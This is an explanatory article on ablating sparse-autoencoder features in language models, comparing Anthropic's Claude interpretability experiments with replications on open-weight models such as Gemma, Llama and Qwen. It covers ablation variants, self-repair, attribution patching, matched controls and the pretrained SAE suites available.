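# Ablation experiments from Claude to open-weight models: what carries over when pretrained sparse autoencoders are used

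## What are ablation and sparse autoencoders, and why repeat Anthropic's experiments on open models?

Ablation means removing part of a neural network's internal activity, or replacing it with a neutral value, and observing how the output changes. Since 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, has published experiments in which its researchers removed, exchanged or amplified parts of Claude's activity to find out what those parts do. Outsiders cannot access Claude's internal activity, so they repeat the experiments on open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download and change. They often also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few parts that are easier to interpret. Usually another group has trained and released the SAE.

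### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of component that add to it: attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process information within one position through units called neurons. At the first layer, the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, multiplying it by one fixed matrix gives a score for every possible next token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper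 of July 2026. The residual stream's values at one layer and one position make up an activation, usually written h.

Anyone who has the parameters can print h, but the numbers mean little on their own. Researchers first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, such as a cat neuron, and found that a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy version of what seems to happen instead, in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this saves nothing, but a hundred neurons form 4,950. If cat and chair come up at once, however, all three neurons fire, just as they would for cat and bread, so the scheme works well only when few concepts are active at the same time.

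*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the first of the large Claude studies, bases its approach on two more general hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeats this example but cautions that linearity holds in many cases, not all. Linearity is useful for ablation because, if a concept is a direction, one can subtract that direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

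### The sparse autoencoder

The directions do not come with a list. An SAE has to learn one from a large sample of activations, and it does so with two equations. The first, the encoder, turns an activation h into a set of feature strengths f. The second, the decoder, turns f back into an approximation of h:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The SAE learns the matrices W and the constants b. Each row of W_enc is a pattern that the encoder compares with h, and a close match gives a large number. The function σ then sets negative results to zero or, in some later designs, keeps only the k largest. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature on that token. Each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder direction, the vector it contributes to ĥ. The reconstructed activation ĥ is therefore the sum of these directions weighted by their strengths, plus a constant. The reconstruction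 error is the difference h − ĥ.

The width of an SAE is the number of features in its dictionary, which is normally much larger than the number of entries in h. L0 is the average number of features with nonzero strength per token. An SAE is sparse when L0 is tiny compared with the width, and this sparsity makes it possible to undo the cat-and-chair scheme.

Training has to balance accuracy against sparsity. Templeton and colleagues minimised the squared length of h − ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature strengths, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. Without that factor, the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

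Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so as much as 35% may be unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves just under 12 million that did.

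The training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies. It doesn't measure meaning, so a feature may not match anything a person would recognise.

### Where the labels come from

The features of a newly trained SAE are numbered but not labeled. There are tens of thousands or millions of them, too many to label by hand, so researchers use a second language model. They run a large body of text through the model under study, collect the passages that activate a feature, and prompt the second model to describe what those passages have in common. They score the description by testing how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature activates in other texts.

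*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a fairly careful way to write and test explanations of features. One model receives up to ten of the passages with the strongest activations and five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations, and writes a one-sentence explanation. A different model then receives only that sentence and a passage it has not seen, and predicts whether the feature is active. The test set contains up to 50 passages where the feature is active, 50 random ones where it is not, and up to 50 harder cases where the feature is inactive but another with a similar decoder direction is active. The harder cases matter because a vague explanation can distinguish passages about coffee from those about quantum physics but not from those about tea.

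Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well passages fitted the descriptions of Claude 3 Sonnet's features, from 0 (irrelevant throughout) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). For four features picked for being straightforward, passages that activated the feature strongly fitted its description well, and those that activated it weakly fitted less well. These ratings measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature fires. The researchers found it much harder to measure whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present.

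A feature's label can look good and still mislead. *DECODE* (2026), a study of the labelling process, describes feature absorption, in which a feature appears to track a concept but fails to fire in some arbitrary cases, where a different feature fires instead. Each feature looks clean on its own, so testing one at a time misses the problem, and an experimenter who removes only the first has not removed the concept.

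Labels can also overstate what a feature represents. In an SAE for Llama 3.1, Ronge and colleagues examined a feature automatically labelled "references to coffee" and found that it fires on the letters "coff", in "coffin" as well as in "coffee shop". They then suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The unaltered model immediately wrote "coffin", but with the feature suppressed it used other words, such as "casket". This supports what the activations suggested, that the feature responds to the letters rather than to coffee.

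A label that correctly describes the texts that activate a feature does not establish what the feature does. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) acknowledges that the contexts in which a feature fires have no inherent reason to match its effect on the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis, and they rate a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. They also cite work in which language models with randomised weights yielded aggregate interpretability scores similar to those of trained models in several settings, so a good score doesn't necessarily show that the SAE has found anything the model learned.

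### Testing a feature by changing it

To find out whether a feature affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the feature and observe the result. When Anthropic announced the Claude 3 Sonnet work, it argued that if manipulating a feature changes behaviour in the corresponding way, the feature does more than correlate with concepts in the input. Ronge and colleagues adopt a similar standard, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output.

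Four interventions recur in this literature. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. Patching replaces an activation, or part of one, with its value on another input or with a value the experimenter chooses. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text. Clamping fixes a feature's strength at a chosen value regardless of the input.

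All four interventions resemble operations on a sound engineer's mixing desk, because a mix is also a sum of channels. Ablation is like muting the vocals, and patching is like replacing them with the vocals from another take. Steering is like adding a set amount of vocals to whatever is already there, and clamping is like holding the vocals at one loudness whether or not anyone is singing. Ablation can mislead if a second microphone also picks up the singer, because muting the first then changes little even though it was carrying the voice.

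Lamsiyah and colleagues note that redundant pathways in a language model can make a feature dispensable under ablation even though the model normally uses it. They also describe the opposite error, in a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues where patching changes the model's answer through a pathway that was dormant until the experimenter intervened. Researchers therefore need further controls, beyond a successful edit, to show how the model works without intervention. Ablation procedures also use different arithmetic, which determines how much they remove and what they leave in place.

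### A second model and a second dictionary

The Claude experiments at issue span a little over two years:

- **May 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet.** Templeton and colleagues clamped single SAE features, and Anthropic opened one such altered model, Golden Gate Claude, to the public for 24 hours.
- **October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet.** Anthropic steered with 29 features and measured social bias and general ability.
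- **March 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku.** Lindsey and colleagues inhibited and swapped groups of features to test attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which on a single prompt.
- **September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5.** For the safety assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), researchers steered along SAE features related to evaluations, as Hua summarises it.
- **October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with older models.** *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes injecting the vector for a concept and asking the model whether it notices anything.
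- **April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5.** Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, steered with vectors for emotions.
- **July 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5.** *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports ablations in the J-space, which consists of sparse combinations of directions that each make the model likelier to say a particular word.

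Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun these experiments on Claude, because the company does not release the model's parameters. Templeton and colleagues also state that, for safety and competitive reasons, they did not report the model's size and left the units off certain plots. An independent check has to use a different model, and if the experiment relied on an SAE, it needs a different SAE too, because an SAE fits only the activations it was trained on. Ronge and colleagues, for example, used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and released SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer, while Anthropic's largest SAE had 34 million features for a single layer. If such a repetition fails, the original finding may be narrower than it looked, Llama may differ from Claude, or the smaller SAE may lack the relevant feature.

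Repeating Anthropic's experiments on open models is informative only if the same features turn up in different models. Ronge and colleagues state this assumption, called universality, openly, and borrow a distinction between two versions of it. The strong version says that all models necessarily converge on certain fundamental computational units. The weak version says that features depend on task, data and architecture, and that models under similar constraints converge on similar solutions and hence similar features. They adopt the weak version and assume that results on Llama are indicative, if not representative, of Anthropic's work on Claude.

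There is some evidence for the weak version. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) found that similarities between SAE features persist across language models of different sizes. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four models from separate families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as a dedicated SAE for each model, and descriptions of its features carried over from one model to another. Some of this agreement comes from the training objective, which requires the features selected for one model to reconstruct the activations of the others. The four are also base models of about a billion parameters, so they differ greatly from a Claude model, which has been further trained as an assistant.

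The same study is less encouraging about the SAEs that people download, each of which was trained separately on its own model. Ognev and colleagues note that matching such SAEs after training pairs only a minority of their features. Earlier work that they cite found that most features differ between SAEs even when only the random seed changes. Two models may therefore have much in common even though their published SAEs divide it into different features, and Llama may still represent something that its SAE has no feature for.

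## What exactly happens when a feature is removed?

Researchers use the word "ablation" for at least six different edits. They all start from an activation h that an SAE has split into feature contributions and a reconstruction error, but each passes a different activation to the later layers.

Suppose that an activation has only two entries, h = (3, 4), and that the SAE has no constant terms. Feature 1 has the decoder direction d₁ = (1, 0) and the strength f₁ = 2. Feature 2 has d₂ = (0, 1) and f₂ = 3.5. The reconstruction ĥ is then (2, 3.5) and the error is (1, 0.5). An experimenter who wants to remove feature 1 has these options:

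| Procedure | Formula | New activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | h − f₁d₁ | (1, 4) | What the feature adds on this token, with everything else in place |
| Spliced reconstruction | ĥ − f₁d₁ | (0, 3.5) | How the model runs on the SAE's other features alone |
| Mean ablation | h + (0.5 − f₁)d₁, where 0.5 is the feature's average | (1.5, 4) | What the feature's departure from its average adds |
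| Resampling | h + (1 − f₁)d₁, where 1 is its strength on another input | (2, 4) | What the difference between the two inputs adds |
| Projection | h − (h·d₁)d₁ | (0, 4) | Whether the model needs anything along this direction, whatever put it there |
| Negative clamping | h + (−2 − f₁)d₁ | (−1, 4) | What a push in the opposite direction does |

Anthropic's later experiments also use variants. For example, constrained patching, used for attribution graphs, holds part of the computation fixed, while another variant swaps one of the J-space's word directions for another.

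### The part the SAE misses

Subtraction is the simplest of the six. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of a vision model, uses it because it has no strength to tune. Subtraction keeps the reconstruction error, so the first entry in the example ends at 1 instead of 0. The SAE accounted for only 2 of the original 3, and we can't tell from the arithmetic whether the remaining 1 is more of the same concept or something unrelated.

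Splicing discards the error. In the example, this lowers the second entry from 4 to 3.5, although nobody meant to change feature 2. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), also on a vision model, rejects the method for this reason and adds only the selected feature's change to the original activation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested sets of SAE features on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and found that removing the error terms of the residual stream severely disrupted both.

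Splicing is legitimate when the comparison run also uses a reconstruction. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, keep the error when they measure how ablation affects task accuracy. When they study how one feature changes the logits (the model's scores for each possible next token), they drop the error from both runs. In the example, they would compare (0, 3.5) with (2, 3.5), which differ by exactly f₁d₁. Comparing (0, 3.5) with the original (3, 4) would mix the feature's effect with that of the missing error. Even the correct comparison measures the effect in a model running on reconstructions, and later layers may react differently when the same change is made to the real activation.

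Keeping the error term makes a failed ablation harder to interpret, because the concept may survive in the part that the SAE missed. But on subject-verb agreement, where a model has to choose between "is" and "are", Marks and colleagues eliminated performance by ablating a few features while leaving every error term in place.

Projection removes the whole component along d₁, including what the error and other features contribute to it, since decoder directions in a real SAE are rarely at exact right angles. This can help in cases of feature absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that fires on words starting with S but not on "short". On that word, a separate feature for "short" had by far the largest effect on whether the model could name the first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component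 from that feature's direction and ablated what was left, they found no significant effect, which showed that the "short" feature had carried the spelling information.

Clamping a feature to a negative value does more than remove it. An encoder that sets negative results to zero never outputs a strength of −2, so the edit creates a state that the SAE could not represent. If the model's behaviour changes at −2 but not at 0, the model is responding to the push in the opposite direction, and the experiment hasn't shown that it was using the feature.

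### Zero, the mean or another input

Subtraction sets a feature's strength to zero. Zero is a more doubtful choice for other components, such as attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each move information separately. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for them. A component's output is an average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

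The reference texts determine what counts as the deviation. Mean ablation and resampling delete the information that varies across those texts and preserve what is constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes this as desirable because it isolates the task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the effect with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while inserting activations from an Italian version of the original prompt locates those that deal with language.

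Mean ablation inserts an average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many separate insertions, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out. Suppose feature 1 has strength 2 on a quarter of all tokens and 0 on the rest. Mean ablation would insert 0.5, a value the feature never takes. Resampling would insert 0 three quarters of the time and 2 the rest of the time.

This example suggests that the usual objection to zero ablation is weaker for SAE features than for attention heads, because a feature is already at zero on most tokens. Mean ablation is odder here, since it raises the feature to 0.5 on every token where it was inactive.

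For heads, the choice can reverse a conclusion. A hobbyist trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found an induction feature, one that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. To find out which attention head in that layer drove the feature, the hobbyist ablated the heads one at a time on 2,000 synthetic sequences. Under zero ablation, head 3 stood out:

| Head | Change in the feature under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
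|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Mean ablation did not weaken the feature appreciably at any head. Its largest effect was at head 2, which had seemed irrelevant, and there it strengthened the feature. The 57% drop under zero ablation was probably a reaction to an abnormal input, since a head is unlikely to have output exactly zero during training. Several heads may also contribute to the feature, in which case mean-ablating any one of them would have little effect. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not include resampling.

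Larger studies find similar reversals for circuits, subsets of a model's components and connections that account for one behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits had a small advantage under resample ablation of the rest of the model, on inputs like those used to find them. The advantage was not statistically significant under mean ablation and vanished under zero ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that under mean ablation, one circuit for a programming task scored 0.92 on Llama-3.2-1B, while circuits for the same task scored 0.00 on Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-1B. So if someone repeats a Claude experiment on a new model and also changes the replacement value, they can't tell which change affected the result.

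Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacement values on one scale. They take pairs of statements, one true and one false, that are otherwise alike, and record a neuron's activation on each. Let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ the false value minus the true one. Setting the neuron to v on the true statement then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

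A dose of λ = +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, λ = 0 removes the difference between true and false, and λ = −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the false statement. If a neuron has the value 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then m = 3 and Δ = −2. Setting this neuron to zero gives λ = −3, so an experimenter who meant to delete the signal for "true" instead inserts the signal for "false" at three times its natural strength.

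SAE features are still partly subject to this problem. Zero ablation gives a dose of −1 to a feature that is 2 on true statements and 0 on false ones. Zero is an ordinary value for this feature, but it indicates that a statement is false, so ablating the feature on a true statement supplies the wrong information when the experimenter meant to remove the information altogether.

### Where, when and measured how

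According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), reports often leave several choices implicit, including the replacement value, the outcome and the reference texts. Another is the set of token positions where features are ablated. Hoang and colleagues ablate features only at the last token of the prompt, while Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ablate them at every position except the first.

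Across GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, they examined 548 feature-task pairs in which ablating the feature had a non-negligible predicted effect. In 213 of these, the feature never fired at the last position. Ablating it only there would have changed nothing, and the experimenter might have concluded that the feature was irrelevant.

The measured effect also depends on whether the model generates its own answer. Guo and colleagues give it a fixed prompt and answer and record the probability of that answer, so a small change can't grow by altering the text that follows. In free generation, each token the model produces becomes part of its next input. One altered word near the start can change the rest of the text, and the final difference then combines the ablation's direct effect with the consequences of that word. In a third kind of test, the experimenter stops ablating at the end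 of the prompt, so the features can become active again during the answer.

The most common outcomes are these:

- **Logit difference** is the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends it because it cancels out components that promote both answers. If an ablation lowers two scores from 5 and 3 to 3 and 1, the right answer has lost 2 points but the difference is still 2.
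- **Loss** measures how badly the model predicts real text. It registers general damage as well as the loss of one ability.
- **Behaviour rate** is the share of outputs that show some behaviour, such as a correct answer or a refusal. It is what people usually care about, but it changes only when an output crosses a threshold.

Guo and colleagues give an example of the last problem. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing one set of ten features raised this to 0.457 without changing the model's top prediction, so a count of correct answers would have shown no effect.

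A single study can measure the effects of removing features in several ways. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used pretrained SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to remove the features whose activity rose with how story-like a text was. Prediction loss increased more on stories than on other texts, and the models' own writing became less story-like. Accuracy fell on story completion, with no comparable drop on elementary science questions. Agreement across these measures is better evidence of what the features do than a large change in one of them.

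### Removing the same content at several layers

Liu and colleagues removed 2,529 features from Gemma and 1,211 from Llama, spread across the layers. A concept removed at one layer may reappear at the next, which is a reason to ablate at many layers. However, separately trained SAEs at different layers will often have features for the same content, because the residual stream carries most of its content forward.

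In the worked example, suppose that h = (3, 4) passes unchanged from one layer to a later one, and that the SAE at each layer has a feature with direction d₁ and strength 2. Subtracting the feature at the first layer gives (1, 4), which then reaches the second. If the experimenter subtracts the strength recorded in the unaltered run again there, the result is (−1, 4), the same activation as clamping the feature to −2. The experimenter can avoid this by running the second SAE on the altered activation, but that activation is unlike the SAE's training data, so the feature strengths it gives may be wrong.

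Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, address the duplication during training. They fit a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier one, and train the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict:

r = h_later − (A h_earlier + c)

They add the prediction back to recover the original activation. Each dictionary after the first then mainly has to represent what is new at its layer.

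They also measure whether effects at different layers add up. They replace the activations at several layers at once with SAE reconstructions, record the increase in loss, and subtract the sum of the increases from replacing each layer alone. They call the difference overinteraction, and a value near zero means that the effects add. With ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, overinteraction was strongly negative, especially when few features were active, so replacing the layers together increased the loss much less than the sum of the separate increases. This would be expected if the layers' reconstructions lose much of the same information. With the new SAEs, overinteraction was much closer to zero, except at the sparsest setting.

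On Gemma-2-9B, replacing several layers at once with whole SAE reconstructions raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with the new SAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones. The results for removing only selected features are mixed. On Gemma, the new SAEs did better at changing one targeted concept when the experimenters ablated features at every selected layer. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs usually did better at removing a misleading cue while preserving the information that a classifier needed. The method also requires training new dictionaries, so it doesn't help someone who has downloaded a suite trained one layer at a time. A sensible precaution for them is to report the effect of ablating at each layer alone as well as the joint effect.

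### Self-repair

Even a correct edit at one layer can have a misleadingly small effect, because later layers may compensate for it. This is called self-repair, and it is usually partial. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) lists cases in which self-repair followed the ablation of attention components and the swapping of whole layers. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the Hydra effect study found that after removing a component that raised the right answer's logit by X, its backups restored about 0.7X, so the logit dropped by only 0.3X.

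They suggest thinking of backups as an OR gate, in which either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing A has no effect while B remains. To detect A, researchers can run the model on a prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour and insert A's activation from one that does. The behaviour then appears. With an AND gate, the behaviour needs both components, so removing either one stops it, but inserting only one doesn't produce it. Removal therefore tests whether a component is necessary and insertion tests whether it is sufficient, and neither result implies the other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses a third method, which is to remove the main components first and then look for others that have become important.

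*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a form of self-repair in which nothing has to switch on after the ablation. An early component adds x to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. When the early component is removed, the later one stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, even though the early component was contributing x directly.

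Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the general explanation. In each of four open models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), they varied the dose on one or two neurons that carried just over half of the true-or-false signal, and measured each later component's contribution to the verdict. Plotted against dose, the contributions formed roughly straight lines, whereas a backup that switched on at some level of damage would have produced a bend. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably in proportion to the dose. Of these, 52 worked against the signal even in the intact model, and the other 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well.

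The evidence is good for this task, in which the model's verdict is read at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because they promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of opponents to reinforcers may not hold elsewhere. Removing a vector can also give the remaining ones more influence through normalisation, the rescaling that models apply to the residual stream before a component reads it. The earlier paper *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found this effect important in later layers, but Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to it.

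### Estimating ablations from gradients

An SAE may have tens of thousands of features at every layer, and ablating each one separately would take a separate run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient ∇m, which gives the rate at which the outcome m changes as each entry of the activation changes. If an edit turns h into h′, then

change in m ≈ ∇m · (h′ − h)

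Suppose the gradient in the worked example is (0.3, −0.1). Subtraction changes h by (−2, 0), so the estimate is −0.6. The estimate is −0.45 for mean ablation, −0.9 for projection and −1.2 for clamping to −2. Estimates for the same feature on the same token therefore differ by a factor of almost three, depending on which edit the experimenter calls ablation.

The method predates SAEs. Marks and colleagues applied it to SAE features by treating each feature, and each error term, as a component of the model. They could then estimate the effect of every component with two forward passes and one backward pass, and keep those above a threshold. For subject-verb agreement, about 100 components accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 for most of that of Gemma-2-2B. Explaining half of the performance with neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B.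 The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because an error term counts as one component but can contain a lot of information.

A gradient only describes how the outcome changes near h, so the estimate gets worse when that change is nonlinear. Marks and colleagues found that the estimate underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They corrected this by averaging the gradient over ten points between the original and the replacement, which takes more computation.

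Guo and colleagues checked the estimates against real ablations of single features. When an ablation had any effect, the estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The estimates were less reliable for the size of the effect. Their correlation with the real effects was above 0.9 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models.

Attribution patching estimates are less reliable for large edits and sets of features. For the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the summed estimates for two different sets of ten features predicted that removing either set would make "Italian" more likely. Removing either set made it less likely, although the effects of removing single features tested from each set were close to their estimates. Attribution patching is therefore a good way to shorten a list of candidates, but testing the effect of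 removing a set of features requires actually ablating the set.

### Matched controls

A drop in performance after an ablation could come from losing the specific features removed or from the disturbance that removing any active features would cause. To separate the two, the experimenter runs a matched control, removing the same number of other features that fire about as often and as strongly, and compares the two drops in performance.

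Hoang and colleagues did this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a rule from examples in the prompt. One of their tasks assigns labels to arbitrary sets of words. For example, a prompt might show that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find", then list both words among distractors, and the model has to answer "find". They looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that fired at the last token in at least 90% of examples, across nearly all versions of the prompt. They found nine in one SAE with about 65,000 features.

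Removing the nine selected features while keeping the error term reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When the researchers instead removed nine matched features, repeating this with 20 different sets, accuracy averaged 93.6%. Removing the matched features therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, compared with about 82 for the selected features. Accuracy started at 100% and could only fall because the test used only examples that the intact model had answered correctly, but this applies equally to the matched sets.

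Controls matter even more when the effect is small. On a task that involved copying from a repeated sequence, removing five features from a different type of SAE lowered accuracy to 95.7%. Removing the matched sets lowered it to 98.3% on average, which accounts for more than a third of the drop.

Many studies use a weaker control that matches only the number of features removed. Liu and colleagues compared their story features with ten random sets of equal size, drawn from the whole dictionary. Most SAE features are inactive on any given text, but the story features were chosen because they are active on stories. Removing the random sets therefore probably changed the activations much less, and part of the difference in damage may come from the size of the edit. This objection is weaker against their finding that the damage was greater for stories than for other texts, but the story features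 are more active on stories, so the edit is larger there too. A control matched for activity on the same stories would show how much of the effect is specific to the features removed.

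## Which pretrained sparse autoencoders are available, and how do they differ from Anthropic's?

Researchers can download pretrained SAEs for Gemma, Llama, Qwen and several other model families. The largest suites cover every layer of a model, while Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet covered one. However, the downloadable SAEs have much smaller dictionaries than Anthropic's, and many were made for base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants.

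### The released suites

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's release of more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2. These SAEs have over 30 million features in total, about as many as Anthropic's largest SAE, which covers a single layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to Gemma 3 and adds transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. Training the second suite involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announcement (2025).

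Llama Scope consists of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The interpretability company Goodfire released one SAE for that model's chat version and another for Llama 3.3 70B (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers seven of the team's own models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a separate Alibaba group, describes a suite trained on the chat versions of Qwen3. In June 2026, the group promised to release the suite within months.

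| Suite | Models | Sites and layers | Features per SAE | Activation function | Training text | Base or chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, one middle layer | 1M, 4M, 34M | ReLU | Similar to pretraining text, no chat format | Chat |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs at every layer; for 27B, residual stream at three layers | 16k to 1M | JumpReLU | Similar to Gemma 1's pretraining text | Base, plus three layers of the 9B chat model |
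| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | The same three sites at every layer, plus transcoders | 16k and 256k at every layer; up to 1M at four layers | JumpReLU | Pretraining text; for chat models, prompts and Gemma's replies | Both |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer and sublayer | 32k, 128k | Modified TopK | General text | Base |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Residual stream at layer 19 (8B) or 50 (70B) | Not in the announcement | ReLU | Chat conversations | Chat |
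| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream, every layer | 32k to 128k | TopK | Alibaba's pretraining text | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | Three sites at every layer; for 8B, residual stream at layers 0–8 | 16k, 65k | JumpReLU | Educational web pages | Chat |

The activation function affects how much an ablation removes. Anthropic's SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and were trained with a penalty on feature strengths. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty makes the strengths systematically too low, so subtracting f₁d₁ removes less than the feature's full contribution. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero if it is below a threshold learned for that feature, and its training penalty counts active features regardless of their strength. The same subtraction therefore probably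 removes somewhat more with Gemma Scope than it did on Claude. Qwen-Scope uses TopK, which also avoids the penalty on strengths but keeps a fixed number of features per token, either 50 or 100, so a feature can drop out because others are stronger on that token.

Individual researchers have trained smaller sets, many of which are available on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing and steering model internals. It lists SAEs by Andy Arditi for OpenAI's gpt-oss, by David Chanin for Olmo 3 7B, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, by Bartosz Cywinski for Olmo 3 32B, and by Adam Karvonen for Qwen3. These sets often cover newer models than the big suites, but some are trained for a narrow purpose. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a recent model, but each SAE was trained on only 110 million tokens, all about coding, so it is unlikely to have many features for concepts such as grief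 or flattery. Each Gemma Scope SAE was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of general text.

### Rare concepts in small dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. They also found that, among the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature if its frequency in the training text was above roughly 1/N, where N is the number of features that ever fire.

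For the largest SAE, N was about 12 million, so a word could appear only once in dozens of novels and still have a feature. If the same relation held for a dictionary of 16,000 features, the word would have to appear several times in each novel. This is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates to other models and to dictionaries far smaller than those Anthropic tested. But it suggests that failing to find a specific feature in a narrow SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

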